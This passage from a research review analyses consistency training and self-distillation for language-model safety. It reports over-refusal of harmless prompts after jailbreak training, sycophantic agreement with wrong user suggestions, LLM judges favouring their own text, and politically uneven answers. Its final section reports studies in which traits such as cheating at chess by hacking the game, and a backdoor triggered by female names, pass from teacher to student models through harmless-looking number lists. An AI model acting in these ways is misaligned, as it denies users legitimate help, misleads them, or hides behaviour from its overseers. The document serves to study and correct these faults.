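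Part of the damage comes from how the researchers chose which run to report. They trained with several learning rates and kept the run with the best harmonic mean of safety $a$ and willingness to answer harmless prompts $b$ on separate validation data:

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Averaged over the final tests, BCT blocked 94.3 percent of attacks on Gemini and answered 75.5 percent of harmless prompts, for a harmonic mean of 84. ACT blocked 61.9 percent and answered 88.3 percent, for a mean of 73. A large gain in safety can therefore raise the harmonic mean even when the model needlessly refuses many more prompts. Some other BCT runs blocked fewer attacks but answered more harmless prompts, and a developer whose users rarely ask for anything harmful might prefer one of those.

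Strong protection didn't always bring so many needless refusals. On the older Gemma 2 27B, BCT cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3 to 3.5 percent, almost as low as on Gemini, and the model answered only two fewer XSTest prompts and three fewer from WildJailbreak. The protection was narrower, since a second set of attacks succeeded 17.4 percent of the time, against 8.4 percent on Gemini. Still, this is evidence that needless refusals don't rise by a fixed amount for each gain in safety.

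ACT looks better than BCT on harmless prompts, and on Gemma 3 27B it slightly raised the number answered. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to flag fewer requests as unsafe but to be right more often when it does. But ACT also left more than half of the ClearHarm attacks working on both models in the table. Showing that ACT is more precise would require comparing it with a BCT run that blocks equally few attacks.

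Over-refusal also occurred when the researchers trained Gemini with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the correct refusal more likely relative to the answer the model gave when the request was disguised. After this training, Gemini answered only 63.8 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, fewer than after BCT.

### How a correct refusal spreads

A toy model shows how correct targets can produce wrong refusals. Let $w$ be 1 if a prompt contains alarming words and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h$ be 1 if the request is actually harmful. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are

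$$z=a+bw+ch,$$

where $a$ is the general tendency to refuse, $b$ the effect of alarming words and $c$ the effect of harmful intent. If every training prompt is harmful and alarmingly worded, $w$ and $h$ are always 1, so each training step raises $a$, $b$ and $c$ by the same amount. The data never shows the model which of the three should be responsible for the refusal.

With invented starting values of $a=-4$, $b=2$ and $c=1$, the model refuses 27 percent of the harmful prompts. Training raises this to 97 percent by adding 4.5 to $z$. The table shows what happens to other prompts, depending on which harmless prompts the developer uses to hold the model's behaviour in place:

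| Prompt | Before | Harmful prompts only | With ordinary harmless prompts | With alarming harmless prompts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary words | 2% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 12% | 73% | 56% | 12% |
| Harmful, alarming words | 27% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Ordinary harmless prompts determine only $a$, so alarming words still account for half the increase in refusals. Adding harmless prompts that contain alarming words also determines $b$, and harmful intent then accounts for the whole increase. The last column is an ideal, because a real network has no single number for harmful intent. But the second column explains how a model can seem fine in everyday use and still do badly on XSTest.

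*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) similarly separates a prompt's meaning from its surface words, and tests whether the wording of the refusals affects what a model learns. In one example, a model trained to refuse requests such as how to blow up a house also refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon.

The researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 examples of refusals from an existing safety dataset. A typical refusal had a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by reasons. Another model rewrote the refusals into several versions, keeping the requests and, as far as possible, the rest of the wording the same. This isn't self-distillation, since the refusals came from elsewhere. But the versions differ only in how they refuse, so any difference in results must come from the wording of the refusals.

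| Form of the refusals in training | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest answered | Mistral-7B, XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 49% |
| Stock sentence alone | 48% | 56% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 60% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 75% |

Deleting a sentence from 256 examples raised Llama's answer rate on harmless questions by 32 percentage points. The reasons helped most when they named the request, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal". The two models then answered 80 and 83 percent of the questions, compared with 66 and 69 percent when the reasons referred only to "this kind of behavior".

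The gain came with a small loss of safety on one set of harmful instructions, where training on reasons alone raised compliance from 2 to 6 percent in Llama and from 0 to 6 percent in Mistral. On four benchmarks of jailbreaks and other difficult requests, the two versions did about equally well on average.

Kim and Kim conclude from further analyses that stock refusals make a model rely more on surface words. This makes sense, because the same stock refusal suits every harmful request, so a model can predict it from an alarming word alone. The model has to process more of what the user asked to predict a reason that names the request.

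BCT trains a model to reproduce recorded refusals token for token, including their stock sentences. Irpan and colleagues found that Gemini refused more curtly after BCT than after ACT. After ACT, it gave more explanations and more often played along without giving harmful information. The researchers also trained models on refusals from an older model. Gemma 3 27B answered 69.9 percent of harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training on Gemma 2's refusals, against 89.4 percent after training on its own. Gemini answered more of them after training on the older model's refusals, 87.5 percent against 73.1 percent. Wording might explain these differences, though the older model's data may also have differed in other ways. Running BCT twice on the same prompts, once with the stock sentences removed, would test the effect of those sentences directly.

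### Does on-policy training help?

In on-policy training the student never has to reproduce a recorded refusal, so one might expect it to over-refuse less. Han and colleagues found this on gpt-oss-20b, where BCT and their on-policy method both blocked nearly every attack but BCT over-refused significantly more.

BCT badly damaged this model's capabilities. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 62.6 to 3.5 percent after BCT, compared with 57.6 percent after on-policy training. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 90.6 to 6.8 percent after BCT, compared with 88.4 percent after on-policy training. Guessing on GPQA would score about 25 percent, so a score of 3.5 percent means the model usually failed to give any valid answer. Either refusing the questions or writing nonsense would have that effect.

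On-policy training may not account for the whole difference, because Han and colleagues ran BCT on gpt-oss-20b at ten times the learning rate and with nine passes through the data instead of five. A BCT run with a lower learning rate and fewer passes might have blocked the attacks with much less damage.

Han and colleagues also tested for needless refusals after a different kind of training, meant to make models volunteer safety warnings. The teacher saw a relevant safety fact and was told to answer helpfully, include the warning and not refuse, while the student saw only the user's question. The researchers then gave the students harmless questions from the same subject areas. For each safety fact, they measured the share of questions a model handled properly. They scored the model by calculating the fraction of facts whose share passed a threshold and averaging that fraction over a range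 of thresholds, so a perfect model scores 1. Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b did at least as well as before training. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81, which the researchers attribute to over-refusal on a few facts.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old child. After on-policy training, Qwen3-4B declines to recommend one and explains the choking hazard. The researchers wanted the warning, but a recipe with the tomatoes cut up would have been more useful. We need the teacher's answer to know where the refusal came from. If the teacher also declined, despite its instruction, the student copied a mistake, but if the teacher offered a modified recipe, the student turned a warning into a refusal.

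Akhondzadeh and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that on-policy training can also cause over-refusal. They trained models in rounds, with new attacks in each round. Their method discards harmful requests that the teacher answers when asked plainly, and corrects only student responses that a judge rates as harmful. Yet Qwen2.5-14B went from answering 84.0 percent of harmless XSTest questions to 31.2 percent after five rounds, and Llama-3-8B went from 80.0 to 44.0 percent after seven.

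Qwen refused 40 of the 250 questions before training and 170 after it, so the original model had not refused at least 130 of those 170. Qwen may still have copied some of the new refusals from a teacher in a later round, because each round's student becomes the next round's teacher.

The new refusals were concentrated among questions with misleading wording. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 4 to 64 percent on figurative language, from 8 to 68 percent on words with a second, harmless meaning, and from 4 to 80 percent on questions about harmless targets, such as ending a computer process. On questions about public information, it rose only from 8 to 16 percent. Each category has just 25 questions, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance. Akhondzadeh and colleagues think the pattern suggests sensitivity to surface words, but they warn that it doesn't identify the mechanism.

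Stock sentences can't explain the over-refusal here. Of 100,000 responses that the trained Qwen model gave to plain harmful requests, 99,981 were different, and all but one of its 170 refusals on XSTest were indirect. The researchers compared it with a Qwen model from a rival defence, distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains on fixed refusals. The DAT model gave one identical response 99.66 percent of the time, yet it answered 50.0 percent of XSTest, compared with 31.2 percent for the first model. It was also less safe: at least one attack succeeded on 44 of 100 harmful behaviours, compared with 14 for the first model. Removing stock sentences may reduce over-refusal, as Kim and Kim found, but a model can over-refuse without them.

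Some of the indirect refusals were less harmful than one would expect from the score. In one, Qwen responds that ending a Python process is inappropriate, then gives the commands for doing it. A user would find this irritating but still get an answer.

A developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the over-refusal. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 78.9 to 78.2 percent, while the model stopped answering most of XSTest's harmless questions.

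### What the benign anchor protects

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' models over-refused even though training included a benign anchor. At each step, the student also answered eight harmless prompts, and the loss penalised it for departing from the teacher's probabilities on them. To measure the anchor's effect, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B for one round with and without it, and did the same with ordinary fine-tuning on recorded refusals, which resembles BCT.

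| Training for one round | XSTest answered | Behaviours on which some attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 100% |
| Self-distillation, with anchor | 75.6% | 98% |
| Self-distillation, no anchor | 0.0% | 1% |
| Recorded refusals, with anchor | 40.4% | 51% |
| Recorded refusals, no anchor | 1.2% | 4% |

Without the anchor, self-distillation produced a model that answered none of the 250 harmless questions. It was very safe, but only because it refused everything. Nothing in the training pushed it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The toy model's second column shows a similar but milder effect.

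The anchored model kept nearly all of its harmless answers, but it learned very little about resisting attacks. The anchor may mostly have slowed the training, so one round can't show how much over-refusal it prevents at a given level of safety.

Longer runs are more informative. Three rounds of training on recorded refusals with an anchor cut the share of behaviours open to attack to 2 percent, but the model then answered only 3.6 percent of XSTest prompts. The main self-distillation run on Llama cut the share to 8 percent, and the model still answered 44.0 percent of the prompts. These results favour self-distillation, but the comparison is uneven because the main run also used a lower learning rate and a different anchor, and its teacher had an added instruction to refuse harmful requests.

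Llama's anchor contained 1,000 prompts, half of them harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while Qwen's contained only ordinary conversation. The toy model predicts that Llama's mixture would protect XSTest answers better. Llama did keep more of them, though it still lost 36 points. The two runs differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the anchor.

This anchor preserves whatever the teacher does with a harmless prompt, so if the teacher needlessly refuses one, the anchor rewards the student for refusing it too. Each round begins with a new teacher, so the anchor can preserve a refusal that the model acquired in the previous round. Using answers that a person has approved would avoid this, but the training would then no longer rely only on the model's own behaviour.

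Qwen's results across rounds also suggest that a model can become safer without refusing more. Between the third and fifth rounds, the share of behaviours open to attack fell from 22 to 14 percent, while the share of XSTest prompts answered rose from 25.6 to 31.2 percent. These figures come from a single training run, so the changes may be partly noise.

### A student that doesn't copy a teacher's refusals

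Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, started from a far worse teacher. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which gives a direction $d$ associated with refusing. The teacher is the same model with this direction added to its activations $h_\ell$ at one layer, for every token:

$$h_\ell^\star=h_\ell+d.$$

This teacher refuses almost everything. Asked who Larry Page is, one version replied that it couldn't give guidance on hacking or fraud. The researchers measured refusals on 805 ordinary, harmless instructions from a benchmark called AlpacaEval:

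| Model | Before training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 98.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 96.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 100.0% | 1.2% |

The students probably avoided copying the teacher's over-refusal mainly because of the choice of prompts. They trained on 100 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so the teacher was right to refuse whenever it supplied a target. The method used the teacher's refusals of harmless instructions only to identify tokens typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". Touvron and colleagues had similarly protected Llama 2 by keeping helpful prompts out of context distillation.

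The loss also limits what the student learns. It is a reverse KL divergence, computed on the student's own responses, but it includes only a set $\mathcal{S}$ of 50 refusal tokens:

$$L_t=\sum_{v\in\mathcal{S}}\pi_\theta(v)\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(v)-\log\pi_T(v)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Leaving out the other tokens changes where the loss is lowest. The derivative with respect to $\pi_\theta(v)$ is $\log\pi_\theta(v)-\log\pi_T(v)+1$, which is zero when $\pi_\theta(v)=\pi_T(v)/e$. The student therefore comes to rest at about 37 percent of the teacher's probability for each refusal token, whereas the full divergence would pull it all the way to the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the restricted loss aims for about 0.33.

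Training was also short, with the student seeing each of the 100 requests once, in 25 batches of four. The experiments don't show how much each of these features contributed. Li, An and colleagues did try the loss without the token restriction, but they compared the results on mathematics and programming rather than on needless refusals.

Restricting training to harmful requests isn't enough to prevent over-refusal, because Irpan and colleagues and Akhondzadeh and colleagues did this and their models still over-refused. The restriction stops a student from copying its teacher's refusals of harmless requests, but the student can still generalise too far from the refusals it learns. The SafeSteer students may have avoided this because they had less to learn. They trained on plain harmful requests, most of which they already refused, and their average attack success rate on seven safety benchmarks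 was under 6 percent before training. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell only from 3.75 to 3.54 percent, so it is hardly surprising that this model didn't start refusing harmless instructions.

The two Qwen models improved more, from 2.87 to 0.91 percent and from 4.59 to 1.48 percent. Their refusals of harmless instructions also rose, from 18 to 32 and from 11 to 22 out of 805. These counts are rough because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases, so a useful answer that mentions something "illegal" would count as a refusal. Still, one would expect such increases if correct refusals had begun to spread to harmless instructions.

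AlpacaEval is also an easy test because its instructions resemble the ordinary harmless prompts in the toy model, which rarely trigger a refusal even when alarming words have become a strong cue. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini over-refused prompts that look dangerous. XSTest would be a more demanding test of SafeSteer, especially alongside disguised requests that the original models answer. Those requests would give the students as much to learn as the students in the other studies had.

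## Biased judgments that survive because they are consistent

BCT can correct a biased answer only if the model gives a better one when the cause of the bias is removed from the prompt. Han and colleagues describe a case where this works. They asked Qwen3-8B which of four factors increases the risk of lung cancer, in a prompt that said a leading expert favoured saturated fat. The model recalled a study that pointed to high doses of beta-carotene, but it followed the expert and chose saturated fat. After on-policy training, it chose beta-carotene.

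Suppose instead that a model answers "obesity" when nobody suggests anything, and otherwise follows the user. A perfect student would then change as follows:

| User suggests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated fat | Saturated fat (wrong) | Obesity (wrong) |
| Obesity | Obesity (wrong) | Obesity (wrong) |
| Alcohol | Alcohol (wrong) | Obesity (wrong) |
| Beta-carotene | Beta-carotene (right) | Obesity (wrong) |

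The model used to give one right answer and now gives none. Tests of sycophancy usually include only wrong suggestions, so they would leave out the last row. On the other three rows, the model used to agree with every suggestion and now agrees with one. This looks like a large improvement, but all three answers are still wrong.

### Wrong targets in the first BCT experiment

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 of its own answers to plain questions, half of them with step-by-step reasoning. They didn't remove wrong answers because they wanted a method that needs no answer key. With reasoning, the model's accuracy on the four sets of training questions ranged from 59 to 91 percent. The average weighted by set size is about 78 percent, so roughly 2,200 of the 10,000 targets were probably wrong.

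To measure the effect of a hint, they used the *biased reasoning rate* (BRR). Let $s$ be the wrong answer that the hint favours, $\hat{y}(x)$ the model's answer to the plain question and $\hat{y}(\tilde{x})$ its answer to the question with the hint. Then

$$\mathrm{BRR}=\Pr[\hat{y}(\tilde{x})=s]-\Pr[\hat{y}(x)=s].$$

The second term subtracts the cases where the model would have picked $s$ anyway. This isolates the hint's effect, but it also means that an error the model makes without any hint can't raise the score.

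The researchers trained the model only on suggestions from a user, then tested it on eight other sources of bias. The table gives the BRR in percent. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, it gives the share of responses that changed.

| Source of bias | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
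| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares marking the answers | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| How a bet turned out, instead of its odds | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The eight untrained biases fell from 43 to 27 percent on average. Varying the training hints seems to have mattered, because the fall was only about half as large when the researchers used a single wording of the suggestion.

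The control model trained on its own answers to questions without hints. In theory this should change nothing on average, yet the same eight biases fell to 38 percent. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning service also trained the model on the text of the prompts.

BCT did not reduce the last bias in the table. The model had to say which of two answers was better, and in about half of cases its verdict changed when the researchers swapped their order. Chua and colleagues point out that they couldn't construct a plain prompt here, since two answers must come in some order. BCT also didn't make the model more consistent when they reworded a question without adding a hint. The variation in its answers rose from 1.01 to 1.10 bits, the same as in the control.

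After training, the model's accuracy on prompts containing a wrong suggestion rose from 48.0 to 59.0 percent. It scored 59.4 percent on the same questions without the suggestion. The suggestion therefore barely lowered its accuracy any more, but the model still got about two in five questions wrong.

### Counting a repeated error as a success

Irpan and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models, using MMLU questions with and without a wrong suggestion. All figures are percentages:

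| Model | Avoided suggestion, before | After BCT | MMLU accuracy, before | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

A model passes this test if it avoids the suggested answer, even if it chooses a different wrong one. It can also fail by making an error it would have made without the suggestion. After training, Gemma 3 27B gave the suggested answer 20.5 percent of the time. It got 17.7 percent of questions wrong when they included no suggestion. If the suggestion was equally likely to be any of the three wrong options, about 6 of the 20.5 percentage points were errors the model would have made anyway.

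For Han and colleagues' models, we can calculate this overlap more directly. They asked 2,000 MMLU questions three times each, with the user suggesting a different wrong option each time. These are averages over three models, for training on recorded answers, as in BCT, and for on-policy training:

| | Before | Recorded answers | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the suggested wrong answer | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
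| BRR | 9.7% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Difference | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

By the definition of BRR, the difference is how often the model picked the same wrong option when nobody suggested it, which was 5.7 percent of the time. Each of the three wrong options was the suggestion once, so the models' error rate on plain questions must be three times as high, or about 17 percent. Neither method changed that error rate. A student that copied the plain answers perfectly would still give the suggested answer 5.7 percent of the time, so on-policy training removed about three quarters of the sycophancy it could remove.

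Han and colleagues also report the *invariance rate*, the share of trials in which the model gives the same answer with and without the suggestion:

$$\Pr[\hat{y}(\tilde{x})=\hat{y}(x)]=\Pr[\text{both right}]+\Pr[\text{both wrong, same option}].$$

The second term counts a repeated error as a success. A model that always chose option A would have an invariance rate of 100 percent and a BRR of zero, while getting most questions wrong. After on-policy training, Qwen3-8B had an invariance rate of 89.5 percent but answered only about 81.7 percent of plain questions correctly, so it gave the same wrong answer twice in at least 7.8 percent of trials. Before training, that minimum was 2.9 percent.

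The training data can even teach the student to agree with a mistaken user. For the version with recorded answers, the teacher answered each plain question once, and the researchers paired that answer, whether or not it was correct, with every wrong suggestion. So if the teacher wrongly chose B, the student learns to answer B when the user suggests B.

One of the examples Han and colleagues print seems to be such a pair. The question is what a lighter object hue can lead to, and both the user and the teacher choose "ability to see yourself in it better". Han and colleagues say that every suggestion in the data is wrong, which would make the target wrong too. But the question is so odd that the suggestion may be right, in which case their claim has exceptions.

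### What steady accuracy can show

Accuracy on plain questions barely changed in most of these experiments. This is good evidence that the training did no broad damage, unlike the training that left some model organisms scoring close to chance on MMLU. But we can't tell from accuracy alone which errors remain.

Gemma 3 27B's error rate fell from 18.6 to 17.7 percent of questions after BCT. The training may have fixed the answers to 0.9 percent of the questions and left every other error in place, or it may have fixed all the old errors and introduced new ones on a different 17.7 percent. The first is much closer to what one would expect from a model trained on its own answers, but confirming it would require comparing the answers question by question. It would also require a second run of the untrained model, to show how many answers change by chance.

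Accuracy also counts all wrong answers equally. Two models could both score 80 percent even though one's errors might be scattered while the other's all favour the option listed first. A developer looking for a bias has to check which answers the errors favour, and many judgments have no answer key for identifying errors.

### Models that grade answers

Developers often use a language model to judge answers, including its own. The model can show a bias called *self-preference*, rating its own text above text by others that human readers consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested three models and found self-preference in all the frontier models among them. With a simple prompt, each of the three could also tell its own text from other text more than half the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising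 their own text, self-preference rose linearly with that ability.

This makes a plain prompt hard to construct, as with the order of answers. Deleting the author's name isn't enough if the model can recognise the style. Having another model reword both answers might help, but it could also change their quality.

More recent work questions how much of the measured preference is bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier tests confused self-preference with quality, since a strong model compared with a weak one may be right to prefer its own answer every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises the choice of models in earlier studies, because some used only a few and others had a single pool of models judge one another, so each judge faced a different set of competitors.

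Suppose a model compares 100 of its own answers with another model's, and an answer key shows that its own are better in 70 cases. If it prefers its own answer in 80 cases, its raw self-preference rate is 80 percent, but 70 of those verdicts may be correct. The harmful verdicts would then be the other 10, a third of the 30 cases where its own answer was worse. Some of those 10 may be ordinary mistakes on close calls, so we would also want to compare its verdicts with a third model's on the same 30 pairs.

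A common precaution is to have the model judge each pair of answers in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. This removes verdicts that depend on the order, but it keeps those of a model that prefers its own answer in either position, whether or not that answer is better. If the developer then trains a student model on the remaining verdicts, the student learns this preference from data with the order-dependent noise removed.

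Self-preference can have little effect when a model grades only its own answers. Suppose the grade is $q+b$, where $q$ is the quality of the answer and $b$ is a bonus for the model's own text. If every candidate gets the same bonus, the best one still gets the highest grade. The bonus matters when the developer mixes in answers from other sources or keeps every answer at or above a fixed grade. With a cut-off of 4 out of 5 and a bonus of 1, answers that deserve a 3 get into the training data.

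When a model grades its own answers, the greater danger is that the same fault affects both the answers and the grades. If the model wrongly treats obesity as the answer, it will probably give high grades to the samples that give that answer. Training on the best-graded samples would then tend to amplify the error, even if $b$ is zero.

The evidence that self-grading makes biases grow is weaker than this argument. Africa and Mani's models became more sycophantic on average after self-refinement and self-rewarding, but neither method chose among several answers, so biased selection can't have been the cause. A direct test would measure how often a model prefers the worse of two of its own answers, train it on answers it had graded, and then repeat the measurement on the same pairs.

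### Mirrored prompts

Social biases often appear in plain prompts too. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that reject a conclusion the text clearly supports because it resembles a stereotype. They wrote 2,032 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair that touches on a stereotype and one that contrasts with it, and counted how often a model failed the first but passed the second. The rate was between 4.7 and 18.9 percent for 25 models and zero for the human participants. Comparisons with base models suggest the problem emerges during instruction training.

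These prompts contain no hint to delete, but a developer can use the contrasting question as a second context. If the model answers it correctly, the developer has evidence of how the model should have handled the first question. If the model gets both wrong, the measure records no error.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to politics in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights, and gave models the same instruction about each. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point attack on Christianity but declined to write one on Islam and offered a more qualified critique instead. Either response might seem defensible alone, so readers can see the bias only by comparing the two.

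They score models in two ways, both with another model as judge:

- *Sentiment consistency* compares the two answers for differences in framing, such as caveats that appear on only one side.
- *Helpfulness consistency* rates how fully each answer does what the user asked.

A model that hedged everything could do well on the first score, but it would do badly on the second.

Despite its name, political consistency training rewards a student model for balanced or direct answers, not for matching its own answers. Half of the roughly 1,000 prompts were open questions. For each, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a subtly left-leaning answer and a subtly right-leaning one, then rated where the student's answer fell between them on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward was highest at 3 and zero for useless answers. The other prompts were questions about how good or bad something was, and the student was rewarded for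 answering directly.

Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best frontier model on both measures, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. Qwen also improved from 82 to 98 percent on a separate test of whether a model treats opposing requests alike, by helping with both or declining both. But its sentiment consistency is still well short of equal treatment, because the judge found some asymmetry in at least 38 percent of pairs.

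An instruction alone had less effect. Adding Anthropic's published prompt on even-handedness raised Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 percent but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. Context distillation with that prompt would presumably pass on both changes to the trained model.

Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistency. In their example, someone who hates cats isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. Yet they expect a model that uncritically argues whichever side it is given to score low on sentiment consistency, because each answer would be manipulative. But they instructed the judge to look for asymmetry and to report no bias if the model treats both subjects alike, so two equally slanted essays should pass.

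The results fit the instructions better. On prompts that asked it to argue that something was good or bad, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5 percent on helpfulness, which rewards committing to the requested side. Its sentiment consistency on those prompts was 71.0 percent, the highest of any model.

Two equally false responses could pass in the same way, because the helpfulness judge looks for specific evidence but isn't instructed to check whether that evidence is true. Equal treatment can also be wrong. For example, one of the pairs is veganism and the carnivore diet. If the evidence for the health benefits of one is stronger, a model that praises both equally misleads users.

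Another risk, which Phan and colleagues acknowledge, is that lopsided anchors would teach the student a lopsided idea of balance. An audit found that 97.6 percent of Gemini's anchor pairs differed enough to be usable, compared with 44.6 percent of GPT-5.5's. But the audit checked whether the two answers in a pair leaned in the requested directions and were easy to tell apart, so a strongly left-leaning answer paired with a mildly right-leaning one could pass, and their midpoint would lean left.

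Training also left much of the model's own political leaning in place. Phan and colleagues had Qwen choose between policy proposals and placed it on a scale with American politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0. The researchers suggest using the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate and recommend policies, as the target instead of zero, since the midpoint between two parties isn't necessarily what most people would agree on.

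## Hidden flaws that pass through harmless-looking answers

A developer who suspects a biased judge can compare its verdicts with an answer key or with its verdicts on mirrored prompts. Other flaws are harder to find. This section calls a flaw *hidden* if inspecting the training answers doesn't reveal it. A trait may survive only as a faint statistical pattern in the text. The answers may be right while the reasoning behind them leans towards something worse. Or the flaw may appear only with prompts missing from the training data.

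### Subliminal learning

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. After training, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026, call this *subliminal learning*.

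Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) added a fixed vector to a teacher's activations to make it cheat at chess. The teacher played a chess engine it could beat only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untrained model. Students of ordinary or randomly altered teachers did so in at most 7.3 percent, so training on number lists doesn't by itself cause cheating.

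They also gave a teacher a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. This teacher answered in French when the prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names.

In both experiments, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which contain more information than the numbers it wrote. When a student trained on the written numbers alone, the backdoor needed a dataset 50 times larger. French answers then peaked at 17.0 percent and fell to 8.5 percent by the end. Self-distillation with a KL loss also uses the teacher's probabilities, so it may pass on hidden traits more readily than BCT, which uses recorded text.

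### Why the starting model matters

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A Qwen student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 percent to as much as 59.8 percent. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control.

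A short calculation shows why a shared start helps. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+d$ the teacher's weights, where $d$ is small. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on prompt $x$ with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about $J(x)d$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

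$$u=\eta\,J(x)^\top J(x)\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot u=\eta\,\|J(x)d\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore move partly along $d$, the change that made the teacher different, whenever the two models' outputs on $x$ differ, and never against it. This holds even if $x$ is a list of numbers and $d$ came from training on owls. If $d$ was a small step that lowered some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. A student with other starting weights has a different $J$, so the result doesn't follow. The calculation gives only the direction of one tiny step, so the resulting trait may be too weak to notice.

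In the owl experiment, as in most self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same weights but different prompts. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) find that the system prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that training gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing its numbers, almost nothing transferred. For four of the 16 animals they tested, adding the vector to the untrained model had no effect on its stated preference, and none of those four preferences transferred.

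A single vector probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The best vector Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters raised accuracy to 48.8 percent, well short of the best student's 59.8 percent.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account. They start from the finding that a model's log-probabilities have a roughly linear structure. For a system prompt $s$, a prompt $p$ and a response $r$,

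$$\log\Pr[r\mid s,p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\phi(s)\rangle,$$

where $\psi$ and $\phi$ turn text into vectors. The effect of the system prompt on one response is then

$$\log\Pr[r\mid s,p]-\log\Pr[r\mid p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)\rangle.$$

For most responses this number is small, because they have nothing to do with $s$, but small effects in the same direction add up. Suppose each training example is a vector of length 1, with a component of 0.02 along the trait's direction and the rest in a random direction. After 100 examples, the trait's components add up to 2 and the random parts to a vector of length about 10. After 10,000 examples, the totals are 200 and about 100, so the sum points mainly towards the trait even though no single example would look suspicious.

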